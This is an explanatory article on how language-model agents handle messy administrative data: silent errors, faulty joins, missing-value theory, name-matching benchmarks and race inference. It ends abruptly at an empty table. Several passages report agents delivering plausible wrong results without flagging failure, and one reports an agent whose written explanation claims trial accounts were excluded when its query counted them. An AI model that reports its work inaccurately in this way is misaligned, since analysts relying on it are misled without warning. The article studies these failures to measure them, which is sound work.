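# How reliably language models analyse messy administrative data: name matching, missing values and silent errors

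## Administrative data and errors that raise no alarm

Administrative data are records that an organisation keeps to run a programme or service and that somebody later reuses for analysis. Voter rolls, benefit files, tax returns and hospital admissions are typical. Analysts like them because they already exist. The Public Prosecution Service for Northern Ireland's *Administrative Data Quality Document* lists their size, the span of time they cover and their low cost as advantages over surveys. But a clerk fills in a benefit form to issue a payment, so a field that doesn't affect the payment can stay empty or wrong for years before it matters to anyone.

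Analysts now give such files to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model works as an agent, which means it inspects the files, writes and runs code, reads the results and decides what to do next. Some of its mistakes stop the code and produce an error message. Others are silent errors, which produce no error message and go unmentioned in the output, so the result looks normal. Messy records create many opportunities for silent errors.

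### Why the records are messy

In *Big Data is not the New Oil*, Christen and Schnell (2021), who have worked with population databases for decades, list the assumptions that mislead newcomers. Researchers did not collect the data themselves and often cannot find out which rules determined who was included. The rules differ between offices and change over time, as do the coding systems (the International Classification of Diseases is in its eleventh revision). Two offices may share no identification number, so researchers have to link their records by name, address and birth date, usually with some form of probabilistic scoring. Names are unreliable for this because "Gail", "Gayle" and "Gale" are all correct spellings, and a woman who marries and moves may keep only her first name, sex, and place and date of birth. Some people register twice because they have forgotten the first time. Other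 records describe people who do not exist, such as "Tony Test" of "Testville", whom staff invented to try out the software and never deleted.

American election returns contain most of these problems. A precinct is the smallest unit of election administration, typically with a few hundred or a few thousand voters, and each state decides whether and how to publish precinct results. *American election results at the precinct level* (Baltz, Agadjanian and colleagues, 2022) compiles more than 36 million rows from the 2016, 2018 and 2020 elections. In the 2020 presidential results, Pennsylvania's file listed Joe Biden as "BIDEN, JOSEPH ROBINETTE" and Arkansas's listed him as "Joseph R. Biden/Kamala Harris". In Georgia, Franklin County misspelled the Senate candidate Matt Lieberman as "Lierberman" 40 times, in a state file of 774,906 rows. Some counties put all their absentee ballots into an "absentee"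 precinct that is not on any map. Michigan's 2018 file had rows for "statistical adjustment" with the precinct number 9999.

An analyst may be unable to tell a missing value from a zero without reading the dataset's notes. Nevada law protects the secret ballot, so the state prints an asterisk instead of the counts when between one and nine people in a precinct voted in a contest. The notes to Redistricting Data Hub's *Nevada 2024 General Election Precinct-Level Results* (2026) explain that the file records these entries as "None", which is different from 0, and that precinct totals will therefore not match statewide totals.

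Cleaning messy administrative data takes people a long time. According to the MIT Election Data and Science Lab's *Inside the 2024 Precinct Project*, a team of more than a dozen people needed over 500 days after polls closed to release the 2024 election returns.

### From raw files to a reported number

An agent given the same job runs a pipeline, in which it chooses its sources, loads them, cleans the values, joins the tables, computes a figure and writes it up. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent*, by three OpenAI engineers, Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026), describes an agent that OpenAI's staff use. If an intermediate table comes back with zero rows, the agent looks for a faulty join or filter and tries again. *PrepBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of table-preparation tasks, likewise returns any error message to the agent and allows it up to three attempts at the code. An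 error message or an empty table prompts the agent to try again, but nothing prompts it to do so when a table has lost a tenth of its rows.

An agent can choose the wrong table without triggering an error. The database will reject a query to a table that does not exist, but it will return rows from one that covers slightly the wrong people. OpenAI has about 70,000 datasets, many nearly alike, and one employee complained that some include logged-out users and some do not. In VentureBeat's *OpenAI's AI data agent, built by two engineers, now serves 4,000 employees*, Emma Tang, one of the engineers, says the agent tends to state "This is the right table" and start the analysis.

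Two cases from the MIT lab show that loading data can fail with or without warning. The lab's research director gave several models, since superseded, a poor scan of the 2024 returns from Wallowa County, Oregon, and asked for a clean table. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran into error messages and produced no table, so its failure was obvious. GPT 5.4 produced a table of 839 rows, roughly 64% of the number in the lab's checked version. Someone without that version would have had to notice that about a third of the rows were missing. Each model got a minimal prompt, so the exercise is weak evidence of which is best.

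A classic trap in data cleaning is a column of numbers that contains some text. The standard conversion function in pandas, a Python library for working with tables, stops at the first value it cannot read as a number. With the setting `errors="coerce"`, it turns every such value into a blank, and later sums and averages skip the blanks. The sample script in *PrepBench* uses this setting on a column of registration fees. On Nevada's original returns, strict conversion would stop at the first asterisk, while coercion would turn every asterisk into a blank and make the statewide total too low. The error can be worse where a clerk has typed a comma into every amount of a thousand or more, because coercion then turns "1,200" into a blank but keeps "900", discarding only the large payments.

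A join combines two tables by pairing rows that share a key, such as a person's number. The code stops if one table lacks the key column, but otherwise the join runs. If a key appears *a* times in the first table and *b* times in the second, an inner join, which keeps only keys found in both, returns *a* × *b* rows for that key. The join therefore drops anyone whose key is missing from either table, and it duplicates rows when a key repeats in both. For example, a recipient entered twice in a benefit file, with four quarterly rows in a wage file, ends up with eight rows, and adding them up doubles the recipient's earnings.

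Both faults occur in agents' work. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to place two top-five rankings side by side but merged them without a key. This paired every row of one ranking with every row of the other and produced a tidy table of 25 rows. In another run, an inner join silently dropped a whole year of data. A join can also match every row and still be wrong. Baltz and colleagues warn against joining precincts by name across elections, because a precinct can keep its name while its boundaries change.

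At the computing step, a misspelled column name stops the program, but a missing-value code can be included in an average without causing an error. Such a code is a number or word, like 9999 or "unknown", that stands for an absent value. In an invented file of 1,000 people, suppose ten have the age 999, for "not known", and the other 990 average 45. The computed mean age is 54.5, which is plausible enough that the error could go unnoticed. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives further examples that involve no bad values, such as a query that groups by the wrong column, or one that defines a group of patients by visit date when the question concerned diagnosis date.

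Code that saves a report will fail if the destination folder does not exist, but not if a sentence in the report is false. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* describes a query that counts trial accounts, accompanied by an explanation stating that they were left out.

How common is this? Yan and colleagues audited 580 runs in which DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly verifies its own plan, scored zero on one of three data-analysis benchmarks. In 405 of them, or 69.8%, it had delivered a normal-looking wrong result and reported no failure. They sort silent errors into five types:

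- wrong scope or selection, such as the wrong file, years or people
- wrong transformation, which takes in faulty joins
- wrong calculation
- wrong output
- fabricated or unsupported data

Scope and selection errors were the most common, occurring in 17.6% of all the tasks on which DS-STAR produced an output, followed by transformation errors at 12.4%. DS-STAR ran on only one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and results might differ with another.

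*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) found a similar pattern in an experiment on agents that call external tools. The agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8%. Even the lower figure slightly overstates their ability to detect errors, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked correctly.

### An invented example: 100 missing wages

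In this invented example, a benefit office has 1,000 recipients whose true mean earnings are $20,000 a year. To find that mean, an agent joins the benefit file to a wage file. The join matches 900 recipients, who earn $18.9 million in total. The other 100, who earn $11,000 on average, fail to match because of misspelled names and mistyped numbers. The mean the agent calculates depends on how the code handles these 100.

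| Treatment of the 100 unmatched recipients | Calculation | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | $18.9 million ÷ 900 | $21,000 |
| Count them as zero | $18.9 million ÷ 1,000 | $18,900 |
| Give each the matched average | ($18.9 million + $2.1 million) ÷ 1,000 | $21,000 |
| Use their true wages | ($18.9 million + $1.1 million) ÷ 1,000 | $20,000 |

An inner join gives the first row of the table, which overstates earnings by 5%. A left join keeps every recipient and leaves blanks where it finds no wage. If the next line of code fills those blanks with zero, the result is the second row, which understates earnings by 5.5%. Agents and people routinely write both versions, and both run without an error message. Filling the blanks with the average of the matched wages gives a full 1,000 rows but leaves the 5% overstatement unchanged.

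Counting a blank as zero can be correct. *Challenges in Administrative Data Linkage for Research* (2020) notes that a value can be missing because recording was incomplete, because the person never used the service, or because the link between two files failed. A recipient with no job has no wage record, so zero is right. But a recipient who has a job and whose misspelled name prevented a match has the same blank after the join, and counting it as zero is wrong.

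### When dropping rows does harm

Whether the 900 can represent all 1,000 depends on why the other 100 are missing. Statisticians distinguish three situations. Here, *Y* is the value in question, *X* is what the file records about everyone, and *R* = 1 when *Y* is present.

Values are missing completely at random when the chance of a gap does not depend on *X* or *Y*: P(*R* = 1 | *X*, *Y*) = P(*R* = 1). They are missing at random when the chance depends on *X* but not on *Y* once *X* is known: P(*R* = 1 | *X*, *Y*) = P(*R* = 1 | *X*). Despite the name, these gaps can be highly systematic. Values are missing not at random when the chance still depends on *Y* after *X* is known.

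*Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses* (Hughes, Heron and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the three kinds of missing data with a survey of teenagers' cannabis use. If a printer fault removes the question from some forms, the answers are missing completely at random. If weekly smokers have more gaps, but only because they tend to come from poorer families who attend the clinic less, the answers are missing at random, given family background. If smokers skip the question because they fear their parents will find out, the answers are missing not at random.

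Dropping rows with missing values shifts a simple average by the share of rows dropped times the difference between the mean of the rows kept and the true mean of the rows dropped. In the earnings example, that is 0.1 × ($21,000 − $11,000), or $1,000. When values are missing completely at random, the expected difference is zero, and the only harm is a smaller sample.

When values are missing at random, the plain average is still off, but the file contains the information needed to correct it. Suppose, in the same invented example, that 200 of the recipients moved house recently, that they average $11,000 whether they match or not, and that all 100 failed matches are movers. The 800 who did not move then average $22,250. Weighting each group by its true size gives 0.8 × $22,250 + 0.2 × $11,000 = $20,000, the right answer. If instead the failed matches earn less than other movers, for reasons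 the file does not record, this kind of reweighting will not correct the average. Hughes and colleagues stress that the observed data alone cannot show which of the two cases holds. An analyst can compare people with and without gaps to show that the gaps are not completely random, but any further judgement depends on knowing how the records were produced.

Regression, which estimates how one quantity varies with others, follows a different rule. Dropping incomplete rows generally leaves the estimates unbiased as long as the chance of a complete row does not depend on the outcome, once the explanatory variables are in the model. For example, in a regression of earnings on years of schooling, if people with little schooling tend to leave the schooling box empty, the values are missing not at random, yet dropping those rows does not bias the slope. Multiple imputation, which fills each gap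 several times with plausible values and pools the results, may bias it, because most versions assume that values are missing at random. If low earners are the ones whose earnings are missing, dropping them does bias the slope, unless schooling and earnings are truly unrelated. An agent therefore has no safe default. Even averaging a column and skipping the blanks relies on an assumption about why they are blank, which usually goes unstated.

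### Wrong, undisclosed or unsupported

A figure can run cleanly and mislead in three different ways, and each needs a different remedy.

A reported result can be wrong. In the invented example, "Recipients earn $18,900 on average" is false because the code counted 100 people with wages as having none. Correcting the code fixes the error.

A silent error can rest on a defensible choice that nobody disclosed. The statement "The 900 recipients we could match earn $21,000 on average" is true, but the same figure is misleading without the words about matching. *PrepBench* opens with a small example, a list of conference fees in which "Jagadish" pays $200 on 14 February and "JAGADISH" pays $250 two days later. The average research fee for the quarter is $250 if only the later record is kept and $225 if both are. The request did not specify which to do, and the model's reply states that it kept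 the latest record. That sentence is a caveat, a statement that names a problem in the data or an assumption behind the result, and here it is the only remedy needed. OpenAI's agent asks when a request is unclear and applies a default if no reply comes, such as the last seven or 30 days when the user gave no dates. The engineers say it summarises its assumptions alongside each answer, and a default of this kind is harmless only if that summary includes it.

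The data may also not support any answer. In the earnings example, the overall mean is $18,900 plus a tenth of the unmatched recipients' average earnings. If nothing in the file helps estimate those earnings, no code can supply the missing term. Precinct returns have the same problem. Some states enter 0 votes for a candidate in precincts where that candidate was not running, and Baltz and colleagues found that there is often no way, at scale, to tell those zeros from real ones. An agent asked in how many precincts a candidate ran and won no votes can quickly count the zeros, but it should reply that the file does not contain the answer.

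## Matching names when records share no identifier

In the benefit example, the join missed 100 wage records because of misspelled names and mistyped numbers. Record linkage means deciding which records in different files refer to the same person, organisation or place, and it gets difficult when the files share no reliable identification number. A false match links the records of two different people, and a missed match leaves two records of the same person unlinked. Precision is the share of declared links that are correct, and recall is the share of true links that a method finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

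In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, Dasanaike (2026) compared four linkage programs on the same tasks. fastLink and Splink apply a statistical theory from 1969. fuzzylink uses a paid commercial language model to label example pairs. EnsembleLink, which Dasanaike wrote, runs smaller language models on the researcher's own machine.

### What an agreement is worth

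The statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published the theory behind fastLink and Splink. Their method compares two records field by field and gives more weight to agreements that rarely happen by chance.

Each field has two probabilities. The first, *m*, is the probability that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. It is below 1 because people move, change their names when they marry, and make typing errors. The second, *u*, is the probability that the field agrees when the records belong to different people. An agreement multiplies the odds of a match by *m*/*u*, and a disagreement multiplies them by (1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*).

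Suppose a benefit recipient appears exactly once in a register of a million people. Before any comparison, the odds that a given record is hers are about one to a million.

| Evidence so far | *m* | *u* | *m*/*u* | Odds of a match | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| Surname agrees | 0.9 | 0.001 | 900 | 0.0009 | 0.09% |
| Birth year agrees too | 0.95 | 0.015 | 63.3 | 0.057 | 5.4% |
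| First name agrees too | 0.9 | 0.005 | 180 | 10.3 | 91% |

Agreement on surname and birth year leaves the odds of a true match at only 0.057, because about 15 strangers in the register share both with her by chance (1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.015). Agreement on first name removes most of the doubt, because only one stranger in 200 shares it.

If a misspelling makes her surname count as a disagreement, the factor of 900 becomes 0.1, and the odds drop from 10.3 to about 0.001. fastLink and Splink therefore grade how similar two names are with the Jaro–Winkler score, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives extra credit for a shared beginning. In Dasanaike's set-up, a score of 0.94 or more counted as full agreement and a score between 0.88 and 0.94 as partial agreement, and each level had its own *m* and *u*. The score measures only spelling, so "Robert" and "Roberta", probably two people, score 0.97, while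 "Robert" and "Bob" score 0.50.

Both programs estimate *m* and *u* from the files themselves, without labelled examples, using expectation-maximisation. The program starts from a guess, uses it to compute a match probability for every pair, recalculates *m* and *u* from the pairs weighted by those probabilities, and repeats until the values barely change. To save time, analysts usually have it compare only pairs that share a blocking key, such as surname plus first initial. The program therefore never scores a true match whose records share no key.

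Multiplying the ratios assumes that agreement on one field is independent of agreement on another, both among records of the same person and among records of different people. Twins break this assumption because they share a surname, a birth date and often an address. First names that were fashionable for a few years also break it, because people who share one tend to share a birth year. In both cases, the product overstates the evidence that two records belong to the same person.

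### Ranking candidates instead

To link two files, EnsembleLink takes each record in one and searches the other, ranking its records by how likely they are to refer to the same person or thing.

1. It writes each record as a line of text that includes the field names, such as "first_name=JOHN | last_name=DOE".
2. Two searches each pick 30 candidates from the other file. One search uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The other looks for shared short runs of characters. Together they yield at most 60 candidates.
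3. Four scorers rate every candidate. One averages two cross-encoders, small language models that read both records together. The others measure embedding similarity, overlap in character runs, and Jaro–Winkler similarity.
4. For each record, the program takes the candidate that most scorers rank top as the consensus. A scorer's weight is the squared share of records on which its own top candidate is the consensus. Agreement on 90% of records gives a weight of 0.81, and agreement on 30% gives 0.09.
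5. The candidate with the highest weighted total wins, and the program links it if the confidence passes a cutoff.

The two searches catch different variations. An embedding model places "OKC" near "Oklahoma City", although they share no run of characters, and character overlap easily pairs the typo "Montegomery" with "Montgomery". An earlier paper, *EnsembleLink* (Dasanaike, 2026), reported that the method also linked the neighbourhood "South Ozone Park" to "Queens", which requires knowledge of New York.

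Weighting scorers by agreement can fail when they agree on the same wrong candidate, but the weights made little difference. On North Carolina voter records, equal weights and agreement weights both ranked the right record first 97.8% of the time. On names across languages, agreement weights helped by less than half a point.

fuzzylink takes another route. It computes embeddings for the names, sends selected pairs to GPT-5.2 with the question of whether they match, and fits a logistic regression to the answers. The regression then scores the pairs that the language model never saw. Machine labels seem good enough for this job: *Automatic End-to-End Data Integration using Large Language Models* (2026) found that they produced matchers of about the same quality as human labels did. But fuzzylink labels pairs from the very files it is linking, so in a test GPT-5.2 answers some of the exam questions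 directly. Dasanaike therefore also trained it on separate validation records, and regards that as the fairer comparison. There is a practical catch too. fuzzylink sends the text of candidate pairs to an outside company, which an agreement covering benefit or hospital records may forbid. The other three programs keep the data on the researcher's machine.

### Clean voter files and harder names

The test closest to administrative work used 2,000 North Carolina voters whose address had changed between 2023 and 2025. Each program searched for them among a million records from the later file. Dasanaike gave the programs first, middle and last name, suffix and birth year, but withheld the state's permanent voter number, which identified the correct matches. Dasanaike set the cutoffs for EnsembleLink, fastLink and Splink on a separate labelled sample. The table gives F1 scores in per cent for this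 test and five others.

| Task | EnsembleLink | fuzzylink, trained on other records | fuzzylink, labelling the test records | fastLink | Splink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters who moved | 97.5 | 96.6 | 97.1 | 96.7 | 97.4 |
| Voters who moved, a fifth absent from the later file | 96.1 | 94.3 | 96.9 | 95.6 | 95.3 |
| Names of people, organisations and places in six languages, linked to English | 75.9 | 49.3 | 66.6 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
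| Place names in six languages, with country and region | 95.1 | 83.7 | 93.1 | 32.3 | 31.8 |
| Products from different shops' tables | 67.1 | 59.6 | 70.4 | 40.9 | 38.2 |
| Occupations in the 1940 census, linked to official titles | 53.9 | 40.1 | 65.9 | 26.2 | 26.2 |

The best and worst programs scored less than one point apart on voters who moved. Jaro–Winkler similarity scored 96.9 without a statistical or language model. A language model can add little when a file has standardised names in separate fields and a birth year.

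The result reverses when names are in different scripts, because string comparison finds no letters in common between "Мириманов" and "Mirimanov". All the methods struggle with the census occupations. For example, an enumerator wrote "MINISTER" where the official title is "Clergymen". Fuzzylink reached only 65.9 even with GPT-5.2 labelling the test records directly.

These tasks mix several difficulties, so Dasanaike also altered voter records in one way at a time and tried to link them back to the originals. fastLink and Splink did about as well as EnsembleLink on light spelling errors, dropped middle names and missing values, and both beat it by four to six points on nicknames. EnsembleLink worked in three cases where both failed: when first and last names were swapped, when a single field held the whole name with the surname first, and when the name was in Cyrillic letters. No program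 handled acronyms well.

More fields helped every program, and their scores converged when they had the full record. But extra fields can also make a statistical model miss matches. When half of the surnames had changed and the full record was available, fastLink's fitted model required every field to agree, so it linked none of the altered records. An analyst would see an ordinary table of links that left out the people whose surnames had changed.

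The amount of information in the records can matter more than the choice of program. In the earlier *EnsembleLink* paper, Dasanaike linked election candidates to voter records, with pairs such as "Tim Flynn" and "Timothy Bryant Flynn". fastLink found only 23% of the matches, while EnsembleLink found 99%. fastLink's much higher score of 96.7 on movers in the later test probably owes much to the separate name fields and the birth year, although the two tests covered different people and aren't strictly comparable.

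### People who are not in the other file

Every voter in the main test had a matching record in the later file. In the second version, Dasanaike removed the true record of one voter in five, so any link for those 400 people is a false match.

With cutoffs tuned on labelled records, the methods' F1 scores stay close, but their false-match rates differ. fastLink linked 1.8% of the absent voters to somebody else (about 7 of 400), EnsembleLink 6.5% (about 26) and Splink 8.8% (about 35). fuzzylink linked only 1.0% when it labelled the test records.

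An agent that joins two government files usually has no labelled sample for tuning, so Dasanaike also tried rules that need no labels. fastLink and Splink linked a pair when its match probability reached 0.5, and EnsembleLink linked a record to its top candidate when its cross-encoders scored that candidate at least 0.5. On the benchmark where a fifth of the voters were absent, fastLink scored 95.1, Splink 93.5 and EnsembleLink 89.2. Without any cutoff, EnsembleLink fell to 86.7 because it linked each of the 400 absent voters to someone else's record. EnsembleLink stayed ahead on every other benchmark under label-free rules.

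The likely reason is that 0.5 means different things in the two methods. Fellegi–Sunter programs estimate from the files how rare true matches are among all pairs, and use that estimate as the starting odds. On the voter records, fastLink's and Splink's probabilities were off by only one or two percentage points on average. A cross-encoder's score for two texts doesn't depend on how many other people might fit the description, so similar records get a high score whether they come from a village or a state of ten million people.

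Names in one administrative file are often absent from another. A benefit recipient without a job has no wage record, and people die, emigrate or change their names. Yet the version of EnsembleLink in the earlier paper had to return a match for every record. If it were used to link a benefit file to a wage file, it would assign a wage record to every recipient, including those without jobs. Harder names make the problem worse. In the six-language test, where a fifth of the names had no true match, EnsembleLink wrongly linked 33.6% of those names even with a tuned cutoff, and fastLink wrongly linked 88.4%.

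### Different people with the same name

Two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons have the same name, country and sanctions programme in their records, but different national identity numbers and fathers' names. The rule-based matcher that the data organisation OpenSanctions had used in production gave the pair a score of 0.98, close to the maximum.

*OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 755,540 labelled pairs of records from 293 sources, including sanctions lists and company registers. A rule-based matcher reached an F1 of 91.3%, and GPT-4o, now an old model, reached 99.0%. Both scores overstate how well the methods work, because most of the pairs are matches and answering "match" every time would give an F1 of 87.0%. A third of the pairs are also by-products of earlier merges, such as two records of the same person holding the same office,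 and all of these are matches by construction.

Going by the published error rates, the rules kept apart only 38% of the pairs that were really different, while GPT-4o kept 96% apart. The comparison is a little unfair to the rules, because OpenSanctions deliberately set their threshold low so that analysts would see every possible match. The language models made mistakes mainly on names in different scripts and small data-entry errors, such as a date that was off by one. Claude Opus 4.5 missed 8% of the true matches.

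Smith and colleagues instructed the models to look for contradictions and to answer "match" if they found none, adding that "Absence of data is NOT evidence of difference". This rule suits sanctions records, which often carry identity numbers or birth dates that can contradict each other. It would be a bad rule for two files that hold only names and birth years. In the invented register of a million people, a person shares a surname, first name and birth year by chance with an average of 0.075 others. For 1,000 people who are not in the register, that makes about 75 pairs with no contradiction, which the rule would wrongly match.

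*When Names Cross Scripts* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) introduces MHER, a benchmark of medieval names from sources on the Mongol world. A language model sees two names and answers that they belong to the same person, that they belong to different people, or that the case is ambiguous. In five of the pairs, two different people have identical names, such as two women called Oghul Qaimish. Five models judged these pairs from the names alone, and none of the 25 answers was right. When the models also saw what the sources record about each person's dates, family and office, 24 of the 25 answers were right and the other was "ambiguous".

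The score of zero looks worse than it is, because "ambiguous" counted as wrong and four of the five models chose it for most name-only questions. On the full set of 316 name-only pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol answered "ambiguous" 96% of the time, which is sensible when there is only a name to go on, and was right on all the rest. Qwen3-8B, a small model, never answered "ambiguous" and was right on 67% of the pairs.

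Names can also mislead a model that has better evidence. Given both names and historical evidence, Qwen3-8B wrongly merged 13 of the 54 pairs of different people. It correctly told ten of those 13 pairs apart when Chen and Zhang hid the names and left only the historical evidence.

A database join either pairs two rows or doesn't, so it can't mark a pair as doubtful. A pipeline can treat doubtful pairs differently only if someone builds that in, for example by setting them aside for clerical review, in which a person inspects each pair.

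### What linkage errors do to later estimates

Dasanaike argues that linkage errors bias later estimates and make them look more certain than they are. Researchers tend to treat linkage as routine preparation for the real analysis, and Dasanaike compares this to how researchers handled missing data before statisticians developed a theory of it.

A missed match leaves a blank, like the 100 missing wages, and these blanks can be more common in one group than in another. Suppose that 60% of the women and 60% of the men in a benefit file have jobs. The linkage misses 15% of the working women, many of whom changed their surname when they married, but only 3% of the working men. If the analyst counts everyone without a wage record as jobless, the missed matches alone create a seven-point gap, with an employment rate of 51% for women and 58% for men.

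False matches add values that belong to someone else. Suppose a share *λ* of the links are false, and each false link attaches the earnings of a random stranger. A stranger's earnings are unrelated to the recipient's schooling, so the covariance between schooling and linked earnings shrinks to (1 − *λ*) times its true value, and the slope of a regression of earnings on schooling shrinks by the same factor. If each year of schooling truly adds $2,000 and a tenth of the links are false, the regression gives $1,800. In practice, false matches aren't random, since people who share a name often share a region or background, so the formula is only a first approximation. The standard error will also be misleading, because the software treats every link as certain.

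The two kinds of error can also offset each other in the total. If 600 of 1,000 recipients have jobs, a linkage that misses 30 of the workers and attaches strangers' wages to 20 of the jobless counts 590 people as employed. That total is nearly right, so comparing it with published employment figures would not reveal that 50 people have the wrong status.

### Filling in a missing race column

Some files lack a column that the analysis needs, and analysts then try to infer it from names. In the United States the usual case is race. The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, which combines census tables of surnames with the racial make-up of the place where a person lives:

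P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

The BISG formula assumes that surname and place are unrelated among people of the same race. Dasanaike compared BISG with language models that received a full name and a county and had to return one racial category. The test used voter files from Florida and North Carolina, where people state their race when they register.

Gemini 3.0 Flash was right for 83.8% of the Florida voters and 83.5% of those in North Carolina. A version of BISG that also uses first and middle names reached 78.0% and 78.4%. The samples had equal numbers of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters, so the figures don't give the accuracy for either state's real electorate, which is about 60% White. Gemini's advantage was with Black and Asian voters. In Florida it identified 82% of Black voters, against 67% for BISG, but BISG was better at identifying White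 voters. Gemini doesn't seem to have relied on memorised voter files, since it did nearly as well on North Carolinians who first registered in 2025, after its training data ended.

Most models did less well than Gemini, and changing a model's settings could greatly reduce its accuracy. GPT-5.4 mini classified 73% of voters correctly with reasoning switched off, but only 33% with reasoning set to high, when it labelled 91% of the balanced sample White. Because "White" is a permitted answer, code that checks for invalid categories would not detect these errors.

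Analysts infer race to measure differences between groups, so the main test of an inferred column is whether it reproduces those differences accurately. Mislabelling mixes the groups and usually makes them look more alike. The table shows the true gaps between Black and White voters in Florida, in percentage points, and the gaps each method produced.

| Difference between Black and White voters, Florida | True gap | BISG | Gemini's labels |
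|---|---|---|---|
| Registered as a Democrat | 53.1 | 20.8 | 38.9 |
| Votes frequently | −6.5 | −1.8 | −6.4 |
| Lives in a higher-income area | −28.6 | −12.4 | −24.1 |

Gemini's labels came close on turnout but understated the party gap by 14 points. BIRDiE, a statistical correction for BISG, was more accurate on party but tended to overshoot on income.

Dasanaike then tried to give such estimates realistic uncertainty intervals. The method trained a simple classifier on a language model's labels to give each voter a probability for each race. It drew 500 complete sets of races from those probabilities, computed every gap in each set, and combined the results into intervals. For turnout and neighbourhood income, each compared for three minority groups in two states, the intervals contained the true gap in five of 12 comparisons. For party registration, they contained it in none of six. The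 standard errors were below two points, but the party estimates missed by 24.5 points on average.

The classifier's probabilities were well calibrated in Florida, so predictions made with, say, 70% confidence were right about 70% of the time. Calibrated probabilities can still lead to a badly wrong estimate of the gap between groups. In an invented example, half of the voters with a certain surname are Black and half are White, and 90% of the Black voters and 40% of the White voters are Democrats. The classifier correctly gives each voter a 50% chance of being Black. But when the program assigns races by coin toss, the groups it labels Black and White each come out about 65% Democratic, and the 50-point gap disappears. Repeating the draw 500 times makes the estimate very precise, but it is still zero.

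### When an agent writes its own join

In all of these linkage tests, a researcher had chosen the program, the fields and the rule for accepting a link. An agent asked to merge two files makes those choices itself. It might join on lower-case names, accept any pair above some similarity score, or install Splink, and each of these will produce a merged table.

Dasanaike had to correct three faults in the current release of fastLink, a respected package, before using it. One of them could attach estimated probabilities to the wrong level of agreement when the levels first appeared out of order in the data. An agent that called the uncorrected release could get wrong match probabilities even if its own code were correct.

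Guan, Ge and He (2026), in *Uber-Join*, tested three coding agents, OpenAI's Codex-CLI, Anthropic's Claude-Code and GitHub's Copilot-CLI, on pairs of tables whose names differed in spelling, format or meaning. Each agent had to write and run its own join script, with a stated precision target of at least 0.9. The score is recall, or zero if precision falls below 0.9. Uber-Join is also the name of the researchers' own system, which combines several kinds of join.

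| System and model | Same names in different formats | Names that changed between editions of DBpedia | Tables of 250,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex-CLI, GPT-5.4 | 0.992 | 0.681 | 0.771 |
| Claude-Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.992 | 0.568 | 0.695 |
| Copilot-CLI, GPT-5.4 | 0.923 | 0.604 | 0.698 |
| Copilot-CLI, Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.995 | 0.488 | 0.527 |
| Uber-Join, GPT-5.4 | 0.996 | 0.785 | 0.922 |
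| Uber-Join, Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.996 | 0.753 | 0.949 |

The agents were nearly perfect when names differed only in format, such as "John Smith" and "Smith, J." They did much worse on names from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. Guan and colleagues had removed all exact matches from that data, and the names differed by small edits, added qualifiers or new wording. Readers can't tell from the average scores whether the agents missed links or made too many false ones. A score of 0.68 could mean that every table reached a recall of 68%, or that about a third of the tables fell below the precision target and scored zero.

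A bigger budget did not raise scores on the large tables. Codex-CLI scored between 0.66 and 0.78 at every spending limit from 50 cents to $16, with no upward trend, and the agents stopped after spending less than a dollar. The choice of model mattered more. Copilot-CLI's score fell to 0.280 when it used the smaller GPT-5.4 mini.

Uber-Join's advantage comes partly from a check that the agents' scripts were not required to include. Before Uber-Join accepts a large batch of links, a language model judges a random sample of 100 of them, and the system computes a cautious lower limit for the precision of everything accepted so far. If that limit is still below 0.9 after further samples, the system rejects the batch. On the two harder sets of tables, every result met its target when that target was 0.90 or lower.

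The tables in this test came from DBpedia and the web, and included no benefit files or hospital records. The agents' instructions also included a precision target. People who ask for a benefit file to be merged with a wage file seldom give one, and they seldom mention that some recipients have no job and therefore no matching wage record.

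## Missing and wrong values planted in clean tables

A correctly linked record can still contain a wrong or empty value. In a real benefit file, often nobody knows what the value should have been, so there is no correct answer to score an agent against. Researchers therefore take a clean table and plant missing and wrong values in it themselves. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *RADAR* for 53 questions about real public data, on subjects such as taxi trips, nurses' pay and Olympic medals.

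### Three versions of each table

Twelve data scientists chose public tables with at least 500 rows, cleaned them by hand where necessary, and wrote questions that each have one computable answer. For each question *Q*, a team then wrote a program *f* that computes the answer, and further programs that plant faults. This gives three versions of a table:

- *T*, the clean table.
- *T*ₚ, the perturbed table, in which a program has planted one kind of fault in at least one row and at most 10% of rows.
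- *T*ᵣ, the recovered table, which is *T*ₚ after the proper repair. The repair replaces a bad value if the rest of the table reveals the right one, and otherwise removes the row.

The model receives *Q* and *T*ₚ, and the correct answer is *f*(*Q*, *T*ᵣ). The programs put faults in the data needed to answer the question. If the question concerns rides longer than six miles, they damage at least some of those rides, so that running *f* on *T*ₚ gives a wrong result or none.

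There are five kinds of fault. Missing data are empty cells. Bad values are obvious errors or placeholders, such as −1, 9999 or "TEST". Outliers are numbers too extreme to be true, such as a resting heart rate of 220. Inconsistent formatting means one column mixes formats, such as "22" and "22 lbs". Inconsistent logic means fields contradict each other, as when a trip ends before it starts.

The same programs work on tables of different sizes, which produced 2,980 instances. The main results come from 313 of them, 53 clean and 260 faulty, each with ten columns and about 8,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read). An answer counts as correct only if text and whole numbers match exactly and decimals differ by at most one unit in the last place.

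### A negative taxi fare

Gu and colleagues illustrate the faults with three taxi rides and the question "What is the average fare per mile?"

| Ride | Miles | True fare | True fare per mile | Fare in the perturbed table | Resulting fare per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
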